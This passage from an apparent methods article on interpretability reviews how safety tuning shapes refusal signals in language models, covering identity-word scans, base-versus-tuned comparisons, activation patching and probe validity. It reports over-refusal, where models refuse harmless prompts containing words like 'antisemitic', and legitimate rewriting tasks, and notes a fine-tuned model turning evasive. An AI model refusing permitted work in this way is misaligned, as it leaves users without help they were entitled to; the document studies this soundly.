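before and after every attention and feed-forward step. The change across a step shows how much that step favours refusal, and the researchers compared this change between harmful and harmless prompts. In all 18 tuned models, the feed-forward steps together added more refusal evidence for harmful prompts than the attention steps did. Attention outputs, especially in early layers, were better for telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

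The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 per cent of the positive feed-forward contributions in the base models and 64 per cent in the tuned ones. Predictions of the next word are easier to read from late layers, but that alone would not explain the gap, since Weng and colleagues used the same measure on both versions. However, they used a different input format for each version. When they gave six of the base and tuned pairs identical input, the feed-forward contributions were still stronger after tuning, but their spread over the layers varied between models.

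Zhang and colleagues did not test whether alignment creates the effect of single words. Weng and colleagues' comparison makes a connection plausible, because the feed-forward contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs. But they studied whole prompts, and their tuned models had learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse.

### What each position can and cannot show

It may seem safest to read only the boundary, where the refusal signal is strongest. The trouble is that the boundary is a poor place to look for most other information. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use there. The usual formula is

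effective dimensions = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² ÷ (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

where each *λ* is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, and a single dominant direction gives a number close to 1. At the template token where the model commits to a reply, four open models had between 8.6 and 14.7 effective dimensions. At tokens within the text, the three models with reported figures all had more than 33.

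In such a narrow space, unrelated directions overlap a good deal. Two unrelated directions in OLMo-3 7B would have a cosine similarity of about 0.012 if the activations used every dimension equally. At the boundary token, the 95th percentile of similarities produced by chance was about 0.41. A similarity of 0.3 between a "religion direction" and the refusal direction at the boundary would therefore not be evidence that the two are connected. The control built from random halves of the harmless requests accounts for this overlap, unlike a control that uses random directions.

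A test for moral content that Reblitz-Richardson used at ordinary tokens also failed at the boundary, where directions known to carry moral content scored no higher than chance. Identity may be equally hard to detect there, so a model may still represent nationality at the word even if a researcher finds no trace of it at the boundary.

Some evidence suggests that refusal signals also appear at earlier tokens. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) scores each input token by how closely its activation resembles those from refusals. In three Llama and Qwen models, these scores were clearly higher when the model refused. This is compatible with the weak correlation at the harm word's own token, because a token's activation can reflect everything before it in the prompt. The paper also compares refused prompts with answered ones, rather than two versions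 of one prompt that differ by a word.

For an identity word, the researcher should report activations at both the word's own token and the boundary, since the former is better for studying what the model represents about the group and the latter for measuring caution. If the tokenizer splits the word, she should read the activation at the last piece, because the model hasn't seen the whole word before that point.

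She should also avoid putting the word at the end of every prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this, so the last token of their harm word was also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues read their harmfulness direction. In "My neighbour is Muslim and works at the bank", the identity word comes before the end of the sentence. The activation at "Muslim" shows how the model responds to the word, and the activation at the end shows how it interprets the complete sentence.

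In models that reason before answering, measurements taken at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning can differ. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers wrote little refusal signal during the reasoning, then suddenly wrote much more at the start of the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe on the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would refuse or answer, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent, and that the signal spikes at the end of the prompt. These results are compatible if the model forms a tendency to refuse early but doesn't start favouring refusing words until it begins its answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this complication by switching reasoning off.

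### A scan of 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues next used their direction to score a whole vocabulary. They appended each word to the same 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, measured how far the word moved the boundary activation along the direction, and averaged the shifts across prompts. The highest-scoring words were slurs, sexual terms, and words for sexual abuse and violent crime.

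In a second scan, which used 40 everyday prompts that the model almost never refuses, "antisemitic" was among the ten highest-scoring words. Appending those ten words to 20 new everyday prompts produced refusal rates between about 26 and 58 per cent. For nine of the ten neutral words paired with them, the rate was at most 2 per cent. In nearly 99 per cent of the refusals, the model treated the appended word as part of the request, so it probably took a question ending in "antisemitic" as a request for an antisemitic answer.

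The paper reports no results for ordinary group names such as "Muslim", "Jewish", "gay" or "Mexican". The high rank of "antisemitic" is not a substitute, because the word describes hostility towards Jews rather than naming them. Zhang and colleagues released the full tables, so anyone using one of the eight models can look up a particular name. However, most of the scanned words were in lower case, and a tokenizer may split "muslim" differently from "Muslim". It is also unusual for a prompt to end with an appended name, so the name's score may not carry over to a normal sentence.

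### How the ranking depends on the prompts and the model

The two scans ranked the vocabulary quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.32. This table gives the percentile of a few words in each:

| Word | Prompts the model tends to refuse | Everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| shoot | 91 | 25 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| hack | 99 | 49 |

Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split either scan's prompts in half, the two halves ranked the words almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The word "hack" seems to add a lot of refusal signal to a prompt that already sounds suspicious, but an unremarkable amount to an everyday one. An identity word could behave the same way, and a researcher who tested it only in friendly sentences would then miss the effect.

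A high score can also be a false alarm. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the everyday prompts, but appending them did not change how often the model refused. On new prompts, the scan with everyday prompts predicted the effects of 40 test words less well than the first scan did (0.55 against 0.92). Part of that gap may be because the model refused the test prompts about half the time, which made them more like the prompts in the first scan. Still, a raised score for an identity word is only a reason to suspect that the model treats the word with caution until the researcher shows that the score goes with a change in behaviour.

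Context also changes the score of a single word. XSTest contains both harmful and harmless prompts that use "kill". When one of each is picked at random, the harmful prompt has the higher boundary score at least 94 per cent of the time.

The word's position in the prompt also affects refusal. In a related experiment, the researchers inserted one unrelated harm word at the start, in the middle or at the end of 130 prompts. Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose by 37, 21 and 37 percentage points respectively, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose by 10, 8 and 29 points. An identity word and its neutral partner therefore have to occupy the same position.

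The models' rankings agreed only moderately. The other seven models' tables correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 (Phi-4-mini) and 0.76 (Qwen3.5-9B). Their scans used only eight prompts each, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Sixty words were in the top 1 per cent for all eight models, which suggests that the models share a core of highly charged words, but a milder word's position in one model is weak evidence of its position in another.

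### The fragment "ians"

In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens that lead 25 models to refuse harmless prompts. They report that Qwen and Gemma models frequently react to "sneak" and "ians". The fragment "ians" could come from group names such as "Christians", "Palestinians" or "Asians", but also from "vegetarians" or "librarians". They do not say which words it came from, so the result may not be evidence about group names.

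Caution is also needed because Pu and colleagues analyzed classifiers rather than the 25 models themselves. For each model, they trained a small classifier to imitate its refusals, then calculated how much each token contributed to the classifier's decision. "Ians" is therefore a token from the classifier's input, and Qwen or Gemma may well split the original word differently. The classifiers were trained on 30,000 prompts from two datasets, one of which, ToxiGen, was built for detecting hate speech, so group names are a likely but unconfirmed source of the fragment.

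The scores also favour rare tokens, because Pu and colleagues divided each token's contribution by its frequency in English:

adjusted score = contribution ÷ frequency

If two tokens contribute equally, but one makes up 1 in 10,000 words and the other 1 in 10 million, the rarer one scores 1,000 times as high. "Ians" hardly ever occurs as a word by itself, so it could reach the top of the list with a small contribution. The finding is a good reason to test plural group names and record how each model's tokenizer splits them, but it is not evidence that any particular name triggers refusals.

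### Three separate word lists

Names, slurs and words about prejudice can all raise a refusal score, but for different reasons, so each type needs its own list and comparison.

| List | Examples | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Muslim, gay, Mexicans | Words of the same grammatical type that name no social group |
| Slurs | Not printed here | Equally strong insults that target no group |
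| Words about prejudice | antisemitic, racist, homophobic | Words for other wrongdoing, such as "fraudulent" |

Combining the lists of names and slurs can produce an average effect that no ordinary name has. Suppose four names each raise the score by 0.1 standard deviations and two slurs each raise it by 1.0. The average for all six is 0.4, higher than at least 90 per cent of the vocabulary in Zhang and colleagues' first scan. It would be wrong to report from this average that "identity words" trigger strong caution, because only the slurs do.

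Real refusals also suggest that group names and offensive language have separate effects. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a legitimate task. For each type of target, they divided its share of the refused posts by its share of all the posts, so a ratio above 1 means models refused those posts disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Several models refused most often on the dataset with the most explicit group names, although only about 20 per cent of the refused posts there contained swear words.

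Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than how toxic a post is overall. This conclusion is less certain than the result for groups, because a share of 20 per cent is hard to interpret without the share of swear words among all the posts. Since every post was hateful, the ratios also do not show how models respond to the same names in harmless sentences.

### Matching the neutral words

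Researchers should match words for length and frequency because these properties affect the score by themselves. Zhang and colleagues could predict a word's shift from its length, frequency and number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.46. A long, rare name such as "Zoroastrian" could therefore score differently from "tall" without being charged. Researchers should match the number of tokens in the model they are testing, since a word that takes one token in Llama may take three in Phi.

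Only the gap between an identity word's shift and that of its neutral partner is informative. Even the sign of a raw shift means little, because about 95 per cent of all words raised the score in the everyday prompts, while 70 per cent lowered it in the prompts that the model tends to refuse.

The word pairs in the original study matched in length but not always in part of speech ("illegal" is an adjective and "compass" a noun). This hardly matters when the word is added to the end of a prompt, but within a sentence, the paired word must also fit the grammar. For example, "retired" could replace "Muslim" in "My neighbour is Muslim", and "plumbers" could replace "Mexicans" in a sentence about people moving into a street.

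It is best to use several partners for each identity word, because any one can be unsuitable. When Zhang and colleagues appended the neutral partners of their ten highest-scoring words to everyday prompts, most of the refusal rates were between 0 and 2 per cent, but the rate for "watercolor" was 9 per cent. If "watercolor" had been the only partner, the effect of the harm word would have looked smaller than it was.

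It is also useful to compare "Muslim" with a second religious word, such as "Taoist", because "Muslim" and "retired" differ both in religion and in any caution the model has learned. If "Muslim" and "Taoist" raise the boundary score equally above that of "retired", the cause may be the mention of religion. If "Muslim" raises it much more, the cause is something specific to that word, although the comparison can't show whether it is caution or an association with danger.

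### Choosing the contexts

The sentences should vary in what they say about the group. Some can mention it in passing, some can describe its members as victims of an attack, and others can ask an ordinary question about its history or customs. Some prompts should sound slightly suspicious but be harmless, because words such as "hack" stood out only in such prompts. Pairing every word with every sentence lets the researcher separate a name's general effect from effects that appear in only a few sentences.

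She should then report the difference for each set of sentences as well as the overall average. If a name raises the boundary score by 0.6 in suspicious-sounding prompts and lowers it by 0.1 in each of two other sets, the average change is about 0.13. That doesn't match the change in any of the three sets, and a reader who saw only the average would miss that the name seems to matter only in the suspicious-sounding prompts.

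## Comparing the tuned model with its base model

Researchers can attribute an effect to safety fine-tuning only if the base model lacks it. If a tuned model and its base model both react to a word such as "trans" in the same distinctive way, the reaction comes from pretraining.

Testing only the tuned model can make a preference look like a result of tuning when the base model already had it. In a survey experiment, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) asked people in Germany and 11 language models to imagine being a landlord and rate how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who are not trans. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.15 and 0.05 points higher. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approving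 answers that models learned after pretraining. That explanation fits Llama, whose base model rated trans women 0.18 points lower. But the Mistral base model already rated them 0.17 points higher, so tuning can't have created that preference.

Even when an effect appears in the tuned model but not in the base model, safety training is only one possible cause. Tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and researchers usually format the tuned model's prompts differently.

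### Three conditions

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, dealt with the formatting problem by running three conditions:

| Condition | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | Base | Plain text |
| B | Tuned | The same plain text |
| C | Tuned | Chat format |

A and B use the same text, so B − A isolates the effect of tuning's changes to the weights. B and C use the same weights, so C − B isolates the effect of the chat format on the tuned model. Comparing A directly with C, which is common, mixes the two effects.

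Suppose a researcher tests three identity words. In each condition she measures how much higher the word scores on the refusal direction than its matched neutral word, with these results:

| Condition | Word P | Word Q | Word R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The gap has a different source for each of the three words, which testing only the chat model would not have shown. For P, nearly all of the gap comes from the change in weights. For Q, the base model already has nearly all of the gap, so safety training doesn't explain it. For R, the gap appears only in the chat format.

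R may depend on the chat format and still be an effect of safety training. That training mostly uses conversations, so a model may learn to be cautious only when the prompt looks like one. A fourth condition, base weights with the chat format, can help test this. If the gap for R is missing there too, the gap depends on both the tuned weights and the format. This result needs careful interpretation, because the base model may never have seen the chat format's markers.

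Tuning and formatting shift the activations for every word, so it is especially important here to compare gaps between words rather than raw activations. The last token also differs, since it belongs to the chat template in C but is ordinary text, such as a colon, in A and B.

The researcher should score all three conditions along the tuned model's refusal direction, because Du and colleagues' results suggest that the base model's own direction may measure something else. A base model that scores near zero on the tuned model's direction lacks that signal, but it may still treat the two words differently in some other way.

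### Making sure the base model can do the task

If a base model doesn't understand the task, almost any effect will seem to be absent. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models as annotators, got usable responses from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model for only 19 of 120 items, probably because the model had trouble with the task format.

Haphazard answers are harder to notice than missing ones. Weeber and colleagues also gave their models questions from the bias test BBQ where the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. The score is positive if the wrong answers tend to follow stereotypes, and close to zero if they follow and contradict stereotypes equally often, as they might when a model answers haphazardly.

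| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.9 | 3.7 |

Weeber and colleagues write that the base models show more bias than the tuned ones, but in their own results this is true only of Qwen. We can't tell from the scores alone whether tuning made Mistral and the smaller Llama more biased, or whether their base models picked answers almost at random, so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped errors cancelled out.

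Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoided much of this trouble by turning their task into a document for the model to continue. The plain prompt described a database of survey records and showed the format with two completed records, on weather forecasts and commuting, that mentioned no group. It ended at the opening bracket of the record they wanted. The Llama and Mistral base models always answered in the right format. The tuned Mistral model did so for only 78.3 per cent of the plain prompts, though the failures were spread fairly evenly across the demographic categories.

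The researcher also needs the base model that the tuned model was made from. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of base and tuned models using the median cosine similarity of matching weight matrices. The similarity was above 0.98 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but practically zero between the tuned OLMo 2 1B and the base model that its developer, Ai2, had released under the same name. The tuned model had evidently been made from another checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), taken at the end of a late pretraining run, and its similarity to that checkpoint was 0.995. Comparing it with the released base model would have mixed the effects of tuning with those of a different training run. The check is quick, and it is easy to interpret because tuning barely changes weights.

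### A tuned model that reads "black" as a colour

*Aligned but Blind*, by Sun and colleagues, is the best-known study of how tuning changes the processing of an identity word. It compares base and tuned Llama 3 models on 9,232 prompts about "black" and "white", written in matched implicit and explicit versions. An implicit prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that black is more related to one and white to the other. The prompts contrast weapons with harmless objects, words for guilt with words for innocence, or unpleasant adjectives with pleasant ones.

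The researchers counted how often the 70-billion-parameter models linked "black" with the negative word. An unbiased model would do this in about 50 per cent of the implicit prompts, where it has to choose, and in none of the explicit ones, where it can disagree.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Tuning nearly eliminated bias in the model's answers to direct questions but increased the bias in its word associations. Two variations of the implicit test suggested why. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's bias fell to 38.5 per cent. When they told the model to treat the words purely as colours, the bias stayed at 93.6 per cent, almost the same as with no instruction. The tuned model therefore seemed to read "black" as a colour unless something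 in the prompt pointed to race.

To look inside the model, they turned to Llama 3 8B and a form of activation patching. They gave the model the prompt "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color. Correct answer:" and recorded the probabilities of "race" and "color". They chose the placeholder "something" because it made the two answers most nearly equal. Then they replaced its activation with one taken from "black" or "white" in an association prompt and recorded the probabilities again. They repeated this with activations from every layer and averaged the changes:

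race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

For example, if patching raises the probability of "color" from 0.30 to 0.42 and lowers that of "race" from 0.30 to 0.23, the score is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. A positive score means the activation pushes the model towards "color", and a negative score means it pushes the model towards "race".

| Words in the prompt | Tuned, implicit | Tuned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
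|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Racial names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "black" and "white", purely as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In implicit prompts, the tuned model's score for "black" and "white" was almost the same as when the prompt defined them as colours. The base model's scores were all close to zero, which Sun and colleagues interpret as awareness of both meanings.

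They also used a method that lets a model describe its own activations, which inserts an activation into a prompt for an explanation and collects the text the model writes. On implicit prompts, the average number of descriptions related to race fell by 74 per cent, from 96.4 for the base model to 24.8 for the tuned one.

Their explanation is that a tuned model's safeguards against racial bias work only when the model represents race. In an ambiguous prompt, the model represents colour instead, so the safeguards stay inactive and the old association between "black" and bad things determines the answer.

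### Testing the readout on a case with a known answer

The behavioural results are striking, but several of the paper's figures make the explanation less secure than it looks. The objections below are inferences from those figures, and Sun and colleagues do not draw them.

The most serious problem is that the method may not work on the base model. Racial names are a test case with a known answer, because a name like DeShawn signals race far more clearly than "black" does in a list with "grenade". The tuned model passes the test, with scores of −0.345 for names and 0.189 for colours. The base model's scores are −0.038 and −0.022, a difference of only 0.016, about a thirtieth of the tuned model's 0.534. Because the base model's scores barely differ between the clearest racial case and the clearest colour case, an intermediate score for an ambiguous word can't show that it represents both meanings.

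One way to allow for different sensitivities is to place the ambiguous case between the two known ones:

position = (colour score − ambiguous score) ÷ (colour score − names score)

A result of 0 means the model treats the ambiguous word as a colour, and 1 means it treats it as race. For the tuned model's implicit prompts, the result is 0.001 ÷ 0.534, or almost 0. For the base model, it is 0 ÷ 0.016, also 0. On this scale, the two models treat "black" the same way. A gap of 0.016 could easily be noise, so this shouldn't count as evidence that they do, but it shows how little the base model's scores support the claim of greater awareness.

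The same test is worth running before comparing a base model with a tuned one. The researcher chooses two contexts that each force a different meaning of the identity word, and checks that the readout separates them in both models. If the readout fails in the base model, she needs a different one.

A related weakness is that each model read its own activations. Tuning trains a model to answer multiple-choice questions, so the tuned model may have answered "race or color?" more clearly even if the activations at "black" had not changed. It may also have learned to avoid the answer "race". Putting each model's activations into the other would help distinguish a change in the representation from a change in how the model reads it.

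The self-descriptions raise the same doubt. On explicit prompts, where the tuned model supposedly does detect race, it gave far fewer race-related descriptions than the base model, 51.9 against 129.6. This 60 per cent drop is not much smaller than the drop on implicit prompts. If tuning made the model miss race mainly in ambiguous contexts, we would expect a smaller drop on explicit prompts. A general tendency to avoid writing about race would lower the counts on both kinds of prompt.

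The contrast in behaviour also comes from the 70B model, but the patching was done on the 8B model. The tuned 8B model showed explicit bias in 61.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.1 per cent for the tuned 70B model. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to better safety alignment in larger models, but it means they looked for the mechanism in a model that lacks the low explicit bias, which is half of the pattern to be explained. On explicit prompts, the tuned 8B model's race-blind score was near zero, so race was about as prominent as colour. The model still gave biased answers most of the time, so any safeguards it had were not working well even when it represented race.

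Part of the rise in implicit bias could come from better instruction-following. An implicit prompt asks for an odd task in a fixed format, and a base model may often answer it at random, which pulls its score towards 50 per cent. The base model's distance from 50 is about a third of the tuned model's:

(64.1 − 50) ÷ (91.4 − 50) ≈ 0.34

A base model with exactly the same association as the tuned one would score 64.1 per cent if it followed the association in a third of its answers and guessed in the rest. Sun and colleagues' figures don't rule this out, and the base model's explicit bias of 49.6 per cent is also roughly what guessing would produce.

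Finally, the explanation depends on safeguards that respond to race, but the study did not measure a refusal signal. A direct test would compare how the implicit and explicit prompts score on the refusal direction. If the explanation is right, racial names should score higher than "black" and "white" in the same association task, and the gap should be much smaller in the base model.

### What the interventions add

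Sun and colleagues found that making race more prominent in the tuned 8B model reduced its implicit bias. This finding is their best reply to these objections because it doesn't depend on the readout or the base model.

In one experiment, researchers recorded the activations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations of the same words in the association prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The link between "black" and weapons weakened most, from 90 to 57.5 per cent. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

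In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous sentences about black and white, each paired with a statement that treated the words as racial. Implicit bias fell to 42.4 per cent, but only to 58.7 per cent when they trained just the later layers. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1 per cent to between 0.5 and 15.1 per cent, depending on which layers they trained.

The first experiment is more convincing because it changed only the activations of two words. Inserting activations from "Color: black and white" would have been a useful control, to check that the effect came from the word "race" and not from the disruption of replacing an activation. But the effect was much stronger in early layers than in late ones, which is hard to explain by disruption alone.

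The fine-tuning result is larger but more ambiguous. In one training answer, Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Training on such sentences teaches a model both to talk about discrimination and to read "black" as a race, and either could make it less likely to link "black" with guilt. Some of the fine-tuned models also became evasive. With all layers trained, 16.8 per cent of responses gave no clear answer, compared with 0.7 per cent before fine-tuning. The paper scores any response that isn't biased as zero, so evasions may partly explain the low explicit bias score of 0.5 per cent.

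Both experiments support the claim that representing race reduces biased associations in the tuned model, but they don't show that tuning made the model represent race less, because neither included the base model. Sun and colleagues could test this by making the same replacement in the base model. If the base model already represents race in these prompts, the replacement should have little effect.

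### Race under-used before any tuning

Rennard and Xypolopoulos reached a different conclusion about where a model's neglect of race comes from. They asked eight models to predict how Americans with given characteristics had answered questions in 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey. For each question, the model had to divide 1,000 imaginary members of a group, such as Black Republicans, among the possible answers.

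The researchers wanted to know which characteristic a model relies on when it gets two. They used the model's errors as a fingerprint. For each group, they subtracted the real distribution of answers from the predicted one. If the error for Black Republicans resembled the error for Republicans more than the error for Black people, they counted party as the characteristic the model had kept. They then checked whose real answers on that question differed more from those of the general population. For each characteristic, they calculated

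deficit = how often the model kept it − how often it mattered more in reality

If race mattered more in 60 per cent of comparisons but the model kept it in only 49 per cent, the deficit would be −11 percentage points.

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the deficit was −10.8 points for race and −5.3 for religion. Tuning the weights (B − A) changed the race deficit by 0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.5 to +4.7. Adding the chat format (C − B) changed it by 0.0 points. For religion, the two changes were −0.6 and −0.4 points.

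A change close to zero means little if the experiment could not have detected a larger one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore calculated the smallest change that the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error also gives an approximate interval for the results where they report none:

| Model and characteristic | Deficit in base model | Change from tuning the weights | Approximate 95% interval | Smallest detectable change |
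|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, race | −10.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 to +4.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama, religion | −5.3 | −0.6 | −2.5 to +1.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, race | −7.3 | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 | 5.8 |
| Mistral, religion | −3.6 | +1.9 | −1.8 to +5.6 | 5.3 |

The Llama results are good evidence that most of the deficit predates tuning, although tuning could have changed the race deficit by as much as 4.7 points without contradicting the data. The replication in Mistral 7B is weaker evidence because it used only two rounds of the survey. For religion, it could have missed a change larger than the whole deficit, so it can't show that tuning left the deficit in place.

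This study also checked that its measure worked on the base model. The base model's predictions for different groups within a category, such as religions, differed on average by 19 to 23 per cent of respondents, compared with 7 to 15 per cent among real people. The base model was clearly using the demographic information, so its deficit did not come from failing to understand the prompt.

It is less clear that the models avoid race in particular. A model that kept one of the two characteristics at random would keep race half the time. If race mattered more in 60 per cent of comparisons, random choice alone would produce a deficit of 10 points. The models' choices were close to random, since they kept the more important characteristic in only 53 to 58 per cent of comparisons. But in a related test that did not use the real answers, the models chose race over other characteristics only 39 per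 cent of the time, so random choice is probably not the whole explanation.

### How both studies can be right

Sun and colleagues report that tuning made a model less aware of race, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that it hardly changed how much a model used race. These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The association prompts use "black" ambiguously and test whether the model interprets it as a race at all. The survey prompts state the respondent's race and test how much weight the model gives it relative to a second characteristic. Tuning could make a model more likely to interpret "black" as a colour in ambiguous prompts without changing how it uses a race that the prompt states. Sun and colleagues' own results suggest this, since the tuned model's readout indicated race very clearly when they used names.

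Neither study fully covers what the other examines. The survey study examines only the models' behaviour, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether the models fail to represent the neglected characteristic or represent it but give it little weight.

Yahia and colleagues looked inside the models for stereotypes about gender, race and profession. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and measured how much more probable the model found the stereotyped version. Adding noise to the word for the group ("Italy") disrupted this preference. The researchers then restored the original activation at one token and layer and calculated

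recovery = (restored preference − disrupted preference) ÷ (original preference − disrupted preference)

A recovery of 1 means that the restored activation brought back the whole preference. The restored activations came either from the model itself or from its base or tuned counterpart. In OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the counterpart's activations worked about as well as the model's own in both directions, so tuning had largely preserved the representations behind the stereotypes. The strength of the preferences changed modestly, in no consistent direction. The profession preference rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama, while the race preference fell slightly in all three models.

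This makes it more plausible that stereotypes survive tuning much as facts do. But the models were small, and they scored ready-made sentences instead of answering a user, so any caution that appears only in conversation would not have shown up.

Studies that follow a model through the stages of tuning have mixed results. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons associated with social bias were distributed across the layers of Olmo 3 7B in nearly the same way at eight points during post-training. It concludes that the pattern comes from pretraining, but it compared only checkpoints from after pretraining, so it could not detect any change before the first one. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) included the pretrained version of the same model. Its overall measure of bias roughly doubled with supervised fine-tuning, to 35.8 per cent,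 then rose to 46.2 per cent after preference optimisation and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Some of the initial doubling may be due to prompt format, because the pretrained model had no chat training and received its questions in a plain question-and-answer format. The later increases are easier to attribute to training.

A base model could also encode a bias without acting on it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out. Most base models in the study almost never changed their answers in response to a misleading cue in the prompt, so the study also tested probes on their activations. The exception was a Qwen base model, which did follow such cues. Researchers working with Qwen should therefore be especially careful about assuming that the base model has had no later training.

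### Separating safety data from the rest of tuning

The three-condition design can show that tuning caused an effect, but not that safety training did. Public tuned models usually combine several stages and many kinds of data, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos say they can't separate the stages. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from each stage for its Olmo models, but such checkpoints help only partly because one stage can contain both safety examples and ordinary instructions.

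A better comparison is between two models that differ only in their safety data. Ai2's public model *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data* makes this possible. It is a version of Tülu 3, a tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, that went through supervised fine-tuning without the safety datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the original model, found that removing those datasets mainly affected the safety scores and left most other skills about the same. If an identity word raises the refusal score in the ordinary supervised version but not in the version without safety data, safety data is the likely cause. The comparison has to use the supervised version of Tülu 3 because the final model also went through preference training.

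Removing the datasets labelled as safety data may not remove every cautious answer, since ordinary conversations can also contain refusals and disclaimers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a stricter filter, in which a language model checked each Tülu 3 training conversation for any sign of safety behaviour, including softened or carefully reframed content. The researchers kept only the conversations that the model confidently judged free of such behaviour, and left the training settings unchanged. This filter suits the study of identity words well, because a model may hedge about a group more often than it refuses to answer.

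Fine-tuning a base model on a few thousand refusals is a poor way to study safety fine-tuning, because narrow training can itself change a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that had each been fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. For each one, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The average difference revealed the subject of the training. Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write about the subject in response to ordinary requests.

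An AI agent that received these results identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39 per cent, even after sending 50 prompts to each model. Minder and colleagues could still detect the traces when they compared the narrowly trained chat models with their base models, although that comparison also includes all the changes from ordinary chat tuning. Broad chat tuning by itself left few or no such traces.

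None of the 33 models had learned to refuse, but similarly narrow training could mislead an identity-word experiment. A base model fine-tuned only on refusals might carry a caution signal in every text, even text about cakes. A researcher could then find a strong signal at "Muslim" that doesn't reflect how a released chat model processes the word. Comparing it with the signal at the neutral word would reveal the problem if the two were equally strong, but the narrow training could also exaggerate a real difference between the words.

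Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces substantially, even with only one unrelated text for every ten training examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also made the model learn the intended facts less well. A researcher who has to train her own models should therefore start with a broad set of instructions and train two models for the same number of steps, one with safety examples added and one without. She should check that the model trained with safety examples refuses harmful requests before she looks at any identity word.

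## Checking whether a probe reads identity or an accompanying cue

A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of activations in its training data. If the sentences about Muslims come from war reporting and the sentences about Catholics come from travel guides, a probe can separate them almost perfectly by detecting violence. Group words also differ in tone, frequency and the kind of sentence they usually appear in, and in a tuned model some of them add a refusal signal. High accuracy shows that the activations differ in at least one of these ways, but not which difference the probe uses.

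### Probes that detected phrasing instead of harm

The best-documented case concerns probes that classify prompts as malicious or benign from the activation at the last token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in *False Sense of Security*. After training on one malicious and one benign dataset, the probes classified new prompts from the same two datasets with more than 98 per cent accuracy. On other malicious datasets, they correctly classified between 0 and 43 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and the training data.

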